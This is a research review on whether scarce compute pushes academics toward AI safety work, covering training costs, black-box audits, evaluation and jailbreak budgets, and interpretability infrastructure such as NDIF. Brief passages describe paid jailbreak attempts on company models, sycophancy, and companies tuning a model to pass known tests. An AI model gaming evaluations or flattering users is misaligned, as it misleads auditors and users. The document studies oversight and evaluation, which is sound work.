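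Much of the encouraging result comes from efficiency methods. Some have no drawback, such as software that translates the model into faster instructions for the chip. Others save memory but make the computer do extra work. One discards intermediate values and recalculates them when they are needed, another divides the parameters and the optimiser's records among the GPUs, and a third moves some of them to the computer's ordinary memory. These memory-saving methods often shortened training, by as much as 71%, despite the extra work, because the freed memory had room for larger batches. On average, the best combination of methods was 4.3 times as fast as the default settings. It also allowed all 20 pairings of Pythia model and GPU type to run on several GPUs, including nine that would not run that way with the default settings.

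The choice of settings needs care because the median combination of memory-saving methods took 2.3 times as long as the best. Searching for good settings takes a few hours for each model and type of GPU, which is short compared with a run of several weeks.

The best times look optimistic, however. By the team's count, training the billion-parameter Pythia model takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to the rule of thumb's 1.8 × 10²¹. To finish in 18 days, four A100s would have to run continuously at about 98% of their rated speed. At 40% they would need 44 days, close to the 41 that the team measured with default settings. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that real runs may have further overheads. A group planning a run would be wise to allow about twice the time in the table.

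Academics can pre-train models with hundreds of millions of parameters, and groups willing to wait longer can train ones with a billion or more. These models are weaker than the companies' best but good enough for controlled experiments, in which a researcher changes one part of the training and observes the effect. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Researchers first credited its success to its training objective, and it took three years for more careful experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Such an experiment needs at least two training runs, and several others usually fail.

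Khandelwal and colleagues add that academics know little about what pre-training would cost them, and that this ignorance is itself an obstacle. This complicates the scarcity explanation, because a group can give up building models based on an unchecked belief about cost. If many groups did, clear information about costs might bring some of them back without new hardware.

### Safety is one of many cheap subjects

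A group with four to eight GPUs for a few weeks can run large automated tests, pre-train small models, fine-tune models of moderate size and examine the internals of any model that fits in memory. The second condition of the scarcity explanation therefore holds for most of the research in question. It does not hold for safety research that changes how a frontier model is pre-trained, and this exception supports the weak form of the claim.

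The strong form of the claim gets much less support, because much research unrelated to safety needs just as little compute. Fine-tuning a model to summarise hospital notes takes the same compute as fine-tuning it to test whether its safeguards survive. Much theoretical work needs only a few small experiments or none. Khandelwal and colleagues' own project was about making training faster, and its 2,000 GPU-hours equal about ten days on eight GPUs.

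In *Super Tiny Language Models*, Guertler, Hillier and colleagues (2024) responded to scarce compute by building small language models rather than turning to evaluation, attacks or interpretation. They complain that academics can no longer train competitive models and that this makes research on both safety and capabilities harder. Their models have about 50 million parameters, and they are looking for designs that get more out of fewer parameters and less data. One of their baseline models took 30 GPU-hours to train. It did little better than guessing on some tests of knowledge and reasoning, but came close to models ten times its size on a test of grammar. The team works in Singapore, so its choice isn't direct evidence about US universities, but an American group with two GPUs could have made the same choice.

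A group that ruled out every subject it could not afford would still have had many to choose from, so something besides cost must explain why it chose safety. Prior expertise, grants or conviction could explain the choice.

A defender of the scarcity explanation could reply that these subjects are not equally attractive to a group with few GPUs. Critics can object that results from a tiny model may not hold for a large one, and Lee and colleagues found that reviewers ask for experiments that researchers cannot afford. Researchers who test or attack a company's best model avoid this objection, because the company has already paid to train a large model. That would give a group short of compute a good reason to prefer testing to building small models.

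The reply is plausible, but it also applies to researchers outside safety, since someone who uses a company's model to answer legal questions or tutor schoolchildren benefits from its scale too. Most academics who study the internals of models don't get that benefit. They have to use small models that they can download, so they face the same doubts about scale as someone who trains a small model.

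## Evaluating and attacking models through a public interface

Researchers who test a company's best model can use only the access the company sells. For a closed model, whose weights the company keeps private, this usually means sending in text and reading the output.

### What researchers do with closed models

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) compared how researchers use models whose weights they can download with how they use closed ones. They wrote it for CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the 2022 compute survey. They chose eight families of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama-2, searched for papers that named one in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited for each family. Of about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights.

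The team did the same for two closed families, GPT-4 and Claude 3. Of 195 papers, 129 used the models. In all 129, the researchers prompted the models, meaning they sent inputs and worked with the outputs. None fine-tuned them, although OpenAI offers customers limited fine-tuning. The team found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned older OpenAI models through the company's API, but only through a special search.

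Researchers did much more with the open-weight models. They fine-tuned them in 67% of the 258 papers, examined their internals in 27%, and compressed them to run on less hardware in 27% (a paper could count more than once). However, Miller and colleagues exaggerated this contrast by dropping papers that only prompted an open-weight model. Their counts show what researchers can't do, or don't bother to do, with a closed model, but not how often researchers only prompt an open-weight model when they could do more.

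Much of the fine-tuning had nothing to do with safety. A team at Ohio State University, for example, trained open-weight models to do better at chemistry. This fits the prediction that researchers short of compute would spread across many subjects that need little of it. Company researchers contributed to half of the open-weight papers and university researchers to 87%, so a lack of GPUs is probably not the only reason to use a released model. Miller and colleagues did not report who wrote the closed-model papers, so it is unclear whether academics rely on prompting more than company researchers do.

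### What outside researchers said they needed

The best evidence for that comparison is older and smaller. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) recorded how researchers accessed the models they studied in 66 safety papers. Of 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 used a model built by the researchers' own organisation, and only one relied on an API alone. Of 18 papers by academics, one used an in-house model, five relied on an API, ten used open-weight models and two used a mixture.

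Access also varied by subject. Five of the six papers that relied on an API alone were evaluations, and none of the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five AI organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cited them, so the sample can't show whether academics favour safety more than companies do.

They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all mainly academics, said that a lack of suitable access often decided whether a project went ahead. One described a university lab that had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". The scarcity explanation describes the same kind of adaptation, but this lab was short of access rather than GPUs. Another interviewee, who wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, was short of both. The project required a practical way to fine-tune a model,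 and the largest open-weight models were too expensive and complicated to fine-tune.

Eight interviewees complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. Without that information, outsiders can record what a closed model does but often have to guess why. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human ratings, then learned after publication that the model had received no such training.

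These limits affected evaluation least. Interviewees thought that many useful tests needed only queries, although a doctoral student warned that fees added up when an experiment needed enough queries for statistical significance. OpenAI subsidised some researchers' fees, and interface credits from NAIRR, the federal computing programme, can also help pay them. An academic who wants to study the most capable models therefore has a reason to choose evaluation even with plenty of GPUs. This supports something like the weak form of the claim, with secrecy explaining part of what is usually attributed to scarce compute.

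### Whether queries are enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, which they define as a structured evaluation to identify risks. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model accepts, so they have to guess which ones matter. Their tests can therefore reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. A company that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answer is little help, because the explanation often does not match the process that produced the answer.

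Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. With queries alone, she can only collect examples and look for a pattern. If she also has access to the internals, she can train a simple classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics. That failure is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of sample conversations.

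Casper and colleagues think a company could let auditors study its model without handing over the weights, either by running their code on its own servers or by inviting them to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality rules could resemble those in financial auditing. Either way, the model would presumably run on the company's machines, so a university group would need the company's permission far more than it needed GPUs.

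Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms at her own company, rejected the argument in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024). She thinks an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and the engineers who will fix the problem should find its cause. She sees a conflict of interest in doing both, because an auditor paid to fix problems has a reason to find fixable ones. She also denies that auditors must guess at inputs, since she works from historical records of how a system treated real people.

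Her reply works well for a system that makes the same kind of decision about thousands of people, such as one that allocates medical care, but less well for a chatbot that might give dangerous help once in a million conversations. The company holds the records of those conversations, and an unreleased model has none. For rare and serious failures, Casper and colleagues have the better argument. Still, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that queries have the advantage of revealing how the system will behave in practice, whatever its internal design. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

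### HELM and its bill

Stanford's HELM gives an idea of what a large academic evaluation cost when researchers mostly tested models on sets of questions. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 42 scenarios, each of which combines a task, a subject area and a language. For 16 core scenarios they measured accuracy and, wherever possible, six other qualities:

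- calibration, or whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right
- robustness to changes such as typing errors
- fairness
- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

The other 26 scenarios examined narrower topics, including reasoning, reproducing copyrighted text and writing disinformation, so HELM was only partly a safety evaluation.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" mainly contributed consistency. Earlier testers had evaluated the average model on only 17.9% of the paper's core scenarios and had prompted models in different ways. Liang and colleagues raised that average to 96% and gave every model the same prompts.

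The work took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario, and the models processed about 12.2 billion tokens in 17.4 million queries. The team paid companies $38,001 in API fees and used about 19,500 GPU-hours to run the open-weight models, which would take a group with eight GPUs more than three months. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the total cost at roughly $100,000. These figures don't include the time of the paper's 50 authors.

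At today's rental prices, pre-training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would also cost at least about $100,000. So the Stanford researchers could afford to do something other than evaluate models, although $100,000 would not have bought them a rival to the best of the 30 models. HELM fits the view that academics gave up competing with the leading companies, but not the view that they were too poor to train anything.

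Most groups can evaluate models for far less. According to Hugging Face, later researchers found that they could run HELM with 100 to 200 times less compute and still rank the models in nearly the same order, which would bring the bill to $1,000 or less. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that running all its models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, cost about $180. Its main tests together cost several hundred dollars in fees, though further analysis on the team's own machines took up to 1,000 A100-hours.

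### What research on attacks needs

The cost of jailbreak research depends first on the access to the model it requires. A study that needs only queries requires API fees and a researcher's time. One that needs gradients also requires GPUs with enough memory for an open-weight model, though one machine is enough for a small model.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, recently tried about 1,500 attacks on the models of four leading companies. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, puts the cost at less than $300 in API credits per successful attack on two of the models. Every attack on the other two failed. The test left out the hardest kinds of attack, so the result is that simple attacks now fail on the best-defended models.

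Skilled labour increasingly matters more than API fees in attacking models. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended models, whereas FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. Judging whether an attack worked also takes more care than it used to. Academics used to count an attack as successful if the reply began by agreeing to help, but some newer models agree and then leave out anything harmful. FAR.AI therefore checks whether each reply really complies, is relevant and covers the points on a prepared list.

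None of this requires a university cluster. A group with a few thousand dollars and a good doctoral student can do useful work on attacks, although it may spend weeks on the strongest models and find nothing.

### Longer tests and higher bills

The falling price of running a fixed set of questions helps researchers less when they test agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. Their 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each, which is roughly 300 times the cost of a HELM query. Most of the difference comes from length, since the average attempt used about 115,000 tokens and the average HELM query about 700.

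*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of these benchmarks at about $800 in fees. The most expensive tests cost far more.

| Test | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A set of models on GPQA-Diamond's science questions | About $180 | *Reasoning Shift* |
| One company model on HELM's 42 scenarios, in 2022 | $85 to $10,926 | Hugging Face |
| One agent on eight agent benchmarks | About $800 (median) | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
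| One agent on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 | Hugging Face |
| One agent reproducing 20 machine learning papers | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks | About $40,000 | Kapoor and Stroebl |

These prices mostly cover a single run, and agents' results vary between runs. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score can fall from 60% on one run to 25% when it has to succeed consistently over eight. Repeating Kapoor and Stroebl's evaluation eight times would cost about $320,000. The shortcuts that cut the cost of HELM by a factor of 100 cut the cost of evaluating agents by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. A group can still save money by choosing its agent carefully. On one web benchmark, an agent that cost $171 scored 42%, while another that cost $1,577 scored 40%.

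A group that stops its agents early to save compute may underestimate what they can do. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes giving models different token budgets for the same tasks. Agents solved about 8% of the narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they had budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably do work that takes a skilled person about 40 minutes, and with 50 million it could do work that takes about four hours.

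Hugging Face gives a price of $15 per million input tokens for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, a single attempt at one task using 50 million tokens would cost at least $750 before any discount for repeated text. A group that cannot afford this will tend to report that a model is less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it is. In this kind of safety research, scarce compute distorts the findings as well as limiting the number of experiments.

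### Who gets in, and for how long

Professional testers have similar trouble. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted some testers as saying that companies now gave them days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Computing costs were soaring, and researchers often had to share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, said much of this happened because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

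Most of the testers Axios quotes work at specialist firms and non-profits. University groups usually wait for the public release, so short pre-release windows matter less to them, but they pay the same rising costs. When a company opens one of its strongest models only to selected users, other groups can't test it even if they can pay.

Companies have begun to give a few outsiders much deeper access. Apollo Research, itself a testing organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late, because some serious failures happen during development. It wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026)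 welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

If this continues, specialist organisations will study the strongest models from inside the companies and most academics will study them from outside. A university group that wanted to do the deeper work would have to win a company's trust or use open-weight models.

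### Whether the results are worth having

Critics of black-box research can fairly say that its findings go out of date quickly and explain little. Companies change and withdraw models, after which nobody can repeat the tests, and a two-year study may end up describing a product that no longer exists. HELM's leaderboards stopped receiving new evaluations in June 2026, and HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that many of its tests depend on companies' interfaces, which may change or disappear. The scores can also be fragile. Liang and colleagues found that differences in prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

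Outsiders still have a reason to test models this way. A company can test its own model more thoroughly than they can, but it has little reason to publish embarrassing results and can't easily run its rivals' unreleased models. Before HELM, several of the 30 models it tested had no public test results, as far as Liang and colleagues knew. A widely used Google model and an Anthropic one had no test in common. The public likewise learned from FAR.AI's comparison that two companies were selling models with much weaker safeguards than those of two competitors. Such a finding may be out of date within a year, but customers and regulators can use it in the meantime.

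Some people doubt that the specialist evaluators are independent. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replies that many of the Forum's 12 member organisations have overlapping staff and grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on existential risk. The head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

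A university salary only partly protects a researcher from these pressures, because academics also take philanthropists' grants and companies' free credits. Academics' tests have public value mainly because academics can publish an unwelcome result and keep their jobs. A researcher who cares about that value has a reason to evaluate models even if she could afford to train them.

The rising cost of agent tests may help distinguish her from colleagues who chose evaluation because it was cheap. If low cost was the main reason, many academics will probably now switch from agent testing to question sets, small open-weight models or subjects outside safety. If they instead seek more funding and continue, cost probably mattered less to their original choice than the strong form of the claim requires.

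## Interpretability research on small open models

Interpretability researchers need to see and change what happens inside a model, so a public interface is of little use to them. Academics in this field mostly download models instead, and they tend to choose small ones that are much weaker than the best available. Compute scarcity would explain this preference, since a group with few GPUs can't hold a large model in memory. But a researcher with plenty of GPUs could choose the same models for several other reasons.

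### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In an interpretability experiment, the researcher runs a prompt through the model, reads some of the activations, changes some of them, and observes the effect on the output. Reading activations can show that the model holds a piece of information, while changing them can show whether it uses that information.

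*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a technique called activation patching, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The researchers give the model two unfinished sentences, one about the city where the Colosseum is and one about the city where the Louvre is. At an early layer, they replace the activations for the end of the word "Louvre" with those for the end of "Colosseum". The model then completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris", so the copied activations must carry enough information about the building to change the answer.

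Interpretability research normally requires the whole model to be in GPU memory. Llama 3.1 8B fits on a gaming card, but the 70-billion-parameter version takes 140 GB, or two of the largest A100s. The 405-billion-parameter version takes 810 GB, more than a machine with eight of those A100s has. A group with enough GPUs for the largest version still has to divide it among several machines and adapt its experimental code to the divided model.

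### What the 184 papers studied

To find out which models interpretability researchers use, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field. They dropped works published before 2019, works without experiments on a model, and works that covered only closed models, custom models or models of a different basic design, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they found the largest model studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

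In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored under 40%. Much stronger models became available for download during this period, and a few papers studied ones that scored 70% or more. The gap in size also grew. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open-weight model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model researchers studied. By 2024 it had 10.3 times as many. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues infer that a lack of capable models can't be the only obstacle, and that engineering and infrastructure may also hold researchers back.

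GPU memory can explain only part of the 60.6%. By the developers' own figures, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored about 45% on MMLU, and Mistral 7B, released that September, scored about 60%. Either model fits on a gaming card, and the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four GPUs for days at a time. Researchers still studying a model below 40% in 2024 could usually have switched to a better one without buying anything. Memory more convincingly explains why so few papers studied models with 70 billion parameters or more.

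Timing probably accounts for some of the rest, because many papers published in 2023 began before these models existed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did not separate university papers from company papers, so their survey can't show who faced the barrier. They also excluded studies of closed models, which left out companies' work on their own best systems. A few models, mostly similar to BERT, had no MMLU score, so they estimated scores from models of similar size.

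### Reasons to choose a small model

Small models have fewer parts to understand. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. A researcher can inspect that many heads one at a time. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), this becomes infeasible in models with 70 billion parameters or more, because the heads can combine in far more ways and a single output may depend on many of them across many layers.

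Even tiny networks are hard to explain fully. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team explained the method that small networks learn for a type of algebra problem. A second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. Given this difficulty with networks that do only algebra, starting with small models is sensible whatever the budget.

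Architecture also affects how hard a model is to understand. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three kinds of circuit (sets of components that together perform a task) across six models. In models whose attention heads share part of their computation, a design intended to make inference more efficient, each circuit was concentrated in one or two heads and easy to disable. In models of comparable size without this design, circuits were spread out and harder to isolate. Six models are a small sample, but the result weakens the argument that researchers must stay with small models to get clear answers.

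Habit and convenience also affect which models researchers study. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 Small partly because so many earlier studies used it, so new results on that model are easy to compare with old ones. Ready-made tools also draw researchers to particular models. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, extra networks that translate a model's activations into a longer list of features, ideally ones that a person can label. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests such labels mainly on Google's Gemma-3-27B, for which the company has released a set of autoencoders.

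Compute scarcity is partly, if indirectly, why researchers choose models that already have interpretability tools. Barez and colleagues report that training an interpretability tool for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. Few university groups can devote that much compute to preparation, so many use the tools that a company has released and study the models that the company picked. A researcher who chose a model for its tools may not think of compute as the reason, though with more compute she could have made tools for another model.

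Apart from compute, secrecy about training data also limits which models researchers can study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, chosen because their training text is public. The researchers needed to count how often each token appeared in that text, which they couldn't have done for a Llama model because Meta keeps its training data private.

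Some questions require many models rather than one large one. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asked whether the same kind of attention head develops at the same time in different models. He ran 36 small Pythia models on a 2022 Mac laptop and examined each at 16 points in its training. There were nine models at each of four sizes, and models of the same size differed only in their random seed.

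A few papers report a shortage of compute. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) left out four models with 32 billion to 72 billion parameters because they would not fit in GPU memory. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-2 Small and mentions the need for a GPU as one obstacle to repeating it on larger models. In both cases the shortage limited which models the researchers used, as the weak form of the claim predicts, but neither paper indicates that it led them to study interpretability.

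### How researchers share one loaded model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, lets researchers experiment on large models that they could not hold on their own machines. It keeps models loaded on shared GPUs and runs other people's experiments on them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how this works:

1. The researcher writes an experiment on her own computer with NNsight, a free software library. Her computer downloads an outline of the model, which gives the shape of each component but contains no parameters.
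2. NNsight doesn't run the experiment yet. It records a list of instructions: where to read activations, what to calculate from them, and where to write the results back into the model.
3. Her computer sends the instructions to NDIF, which already has the model in GPU memory. If the model is divided among many GPUs, each part receives the full list.
4. NDIF runs her prompt through the model. At each point named in the instructions, it carries out her operations before the computation continues. Her changes apply only to that run and leave the shared model as it was.
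5. NDIF returns only the values that she asked to keep, then uses the same copy of the model for the next request.

On an ordinary university cluster, each researcher has to load her own copy of the model and occupies the GPUs until her job ends. If a hundred researchers each loaded the largest Llama 3.1 model, they would need 81,000 GB of GPU memory. On NDIF they can share one copy, which takes 810 GB, and most can wait their turn because an experiment may take only a fraction of a second. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed both systems on models with up to 66 billion parameters. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the cluster and was negligible on NDIF. Sending instructions to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

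Researchers can't share a model in this way while they pre-train it, because training changes the parameters at every step and occupies the GPUs for weeks. NDIF users can train small additions to a fixed model, such as a classifier trained on its activations, but a group that wants to build its own language model gains almost nothing from NDIF. NDIF can therefore help test whether a lack of GPU memory kept interpretability researchers on small models, but not whether they would go back to building models if they had the compute.

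### What happened once NDIF existed

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for NDIF on the assumption that compute was the obstacle. When it announced the $9 million grant, NSF said the size of language models was a serious problem for researchers without enough computing. The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and NSF had committed $6.19 million of it by August 2025, according to the federal record on HigherGov. NAIRR also supports NDIF.

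NDIF (2025) opened the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to all researchers in February 2025. That autumn it began a pilot in which researchers could request other models, and released a website for studying a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code. By June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as "hot", and the 405-billion version and the full 671-billion-parameter R1 as "warm", which presumably means that they load on request. The service had eight H200 GPUs and 24 older A40s. The H200s' combined memory of about 1,130 GB is enough for the largest Llama, but not for that model and the full R1 at the same time.

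Access is free, but users need a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. In April 2026 NDIF listed 32 papers that used it, and two months later it counted more than 110 that used NDIF or NNsight. The larger number is a poor measure of remote use because anyone can run NNsight on their own GPUs. Neither count shows the sizes of the models studied.

It is still unclear whether interpretability papers as a whole moved to larger models. The NDIF team's 2026 conference abstract, *NDIF*, still relies on the survey of 184 papers, which cannot show what happened after the service opened. Recent papers suggest that many researchers still use smaller models. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (August 2026) describes the field's detailed work as mostly about small and mid-sized models. *Prompt Geometry* (November 2026) presents a new method tested on GPT-2 Small and a 0.6-billion-parameter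 model. The work took about five GPU-hours, but the method would be infeasible at frontier scale without further approximations.

In May 2026, *Geometric Evolution Maps* left out four models for lack of memory, including Llama 3.1 70B. NDIF had that model loaded and free to use a month later, and probably earlier. The study may not have used this free access because the work was done outside the United States, because it needed more from the model than a shared service could easily provide, or because the model didn't matter enough to justify learning a new system.

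If memory had been the main constraint, one would expect a clear move to larger models within about two years. No such move is obvious, which counts against the stronger reading of the 184-paper survey, but only moderately, because NDIF keeps few models loaded and its Llama models date from 2024. The most detailed methods also still require a lot of computing when run through NDIF. Barez and colleagues note that probes, the simple classifiers that read activations, need little computing but give only a coarse picture, whereas tracing circuits can take more computing than is practical for a frontier model. A researcher may therefore have access to a very large model but lack the computing to use the method she wants.

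### Whether findings hold in larger models

Scarce compute does little harm to interpretability if what researchers learn from small models also holds in large ones. *Position* (2025) calls for requiring frontier companies to release small versions of their models. It argues that findings from small models carry over reliably because models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, and because abilities improve smoothly with size.

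The first argument is weaker than it looks, because if models become more alike as they grow, small models should be the least like one another and the least like a frontier model. Researchers also disagree about how scale affects superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Position* describes larger models as gradually giving each feature its own direction, which should make the models easier to interpret. *Not All Attention Is Equal* reports the opposite hypothesis, that superposition is more severe in larger models and makes features harder to isolate.

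In experiments, some kinds of findings have carried over between models of different sizes better than others. Trott looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. They appeared at about the same time in all four sizes of Pythia, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions in the network varied much more. In the larger models they appeared somewhat earlier, developed faster and became stronger. Someone who found such a head in one model could therefore reasonably expect to find one in another, though perhaps in a different layer. Trott's largest model had 410 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3.1.

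The main result of *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* held in Gemma models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the general pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. This is better evidence of transfer because it covers two model families and includes sizes that people use in products.

Very small models may work differently from larger ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the 70-million-parameter Pythia got only 30% to 67% of the test items right, while the four larger models all got at least 92.9%, and it differed from them on several other measures. A model that can't do a task well may not contain the mechanism that better models use for it. *MIB* similarly warns that GPT-2 Small may rely on different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. The hardware for a billion-parameter model is cheap, so researchers who can use one instead of a 70-million-parameter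 model probably should.

*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues what papers from two years of a leading machine learning conference report about particular models. Most of the findings it draws from the 2025 conference rest on one model and one dataset. Testing a second model of similar size takes little extra compute, so scarcity is a poor excuse for relying on one, though it is a better excuse for the lack of tests at frontier scale.

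### Teams with full access

Company researchers can study the largest models directly. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, by 2021 Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon for inspecting and changing large models on a remote cluster. It gave each user a separate copy of the model, an expensive arrangement that NDIF avoids. In 2024 Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, and OpenAI researchers did similar work on GPT-4. No university group could have done either study, because both companies keep the weights private.

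Yet company researchers have also chosen very small models. In 2022, when Garçon already existed, Anthropic researchers published an influential study of superposition in toy networks, tiny models built for the study. They could have used a bigger model, but evidently thought they would learn more from one simple enough to understand completely. An academic's choice of a small model is therefore weak evidence of scarcity on its own. A clearer difference between companies and universities is that companies can go on to test an idea from a toy network on a frontier model.

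Academics could also study the internals of closed models if companies ran outsiders' experiments on their own servers, as Casper and colleagues proposed for auditors. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to consider offering a service like NDIF for their closed models. For now, NDIF offers only open models, and *Modelpedia* lists almost no findings from experiments that changed the internals of a closed model.

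## What publication records show about compute and choice of subject

A single project is weak evidence of why anyone chose it, but publication records cover thousands of projects. If scarce compute pushed academics towards safety, universities should have fallen behind in the most expensive research, and safety should make up a larger share of their output than of companies' output. Universities clearly did fall behind, but it is much more doubtful that they specialise in safety.

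### Who trains the large models

Besiroglu and colleagues used a database of about 650 notable machine learning models. They kept models that were highly cited, historically important or better than anything before them, and dropped those that qualified only through wide use, because companies would have dominated that group by virtue of having customers. They called a model large if its training compute put it in the top quarter of models from around the same time. Academic labs produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, companies working without academics trained about 81% of the large models.

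The gap was even wider for models that generate text or images. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one. Self-supervised models, including language models, learn from unlabelled data. The largest one from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Its developers had access to a national laboratory's supercomputers but used less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model.

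The academic share could fall even if academics trained as many models as before. The threshold for a large model rises every year, so a group that trained a model of the same size each year would eventually drop out of the count without changing its research. The figures show that academics did not keep up with the rising threshold, but not what they did instead.

### Compute words in abstracts

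Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning to find out whether academics were producing a smaller share of the research in compute-heavy subjects. They had no record of the compute each paper used, so they counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU", "billion" and "expensive". A 10% rise in these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

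The word list is imprecise because it includes words like "scale", "memory" and "months", which have other uses. Besiroglu and colleagues drew the words from abstracts about models that took a lot of compute to train. Company researchers wrote many of those abstracts, so the count may partly measure how they write. However, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the pattern held when they made reasonable changes to the list.

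More seriously, academics' share of a subject can fall even if no academics leave it. When a subject starts to make money, companies move in and bring GPUs and authors. An academic who starts writing with someone at a company also disappears from the academic-only count, perhaps while still working on the same problem. Academics did not abandon heavy computing, either. Compute words became 17.8% more common in their abstracts over the period, compared with 33.0% in companies' abstracts.

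Besiroglu and colleagues also counted the papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, that studied Google's BERT or its close relatives. The number more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. They take this as a sign of growing reliance on models that companies release. But they did not separate academic papers from company papers, or papers that modified BERT to build something new from papers that examined how it worked. The increase suggests that many researchers found a free model useful, but it doesn't show whether they could have trained their own.

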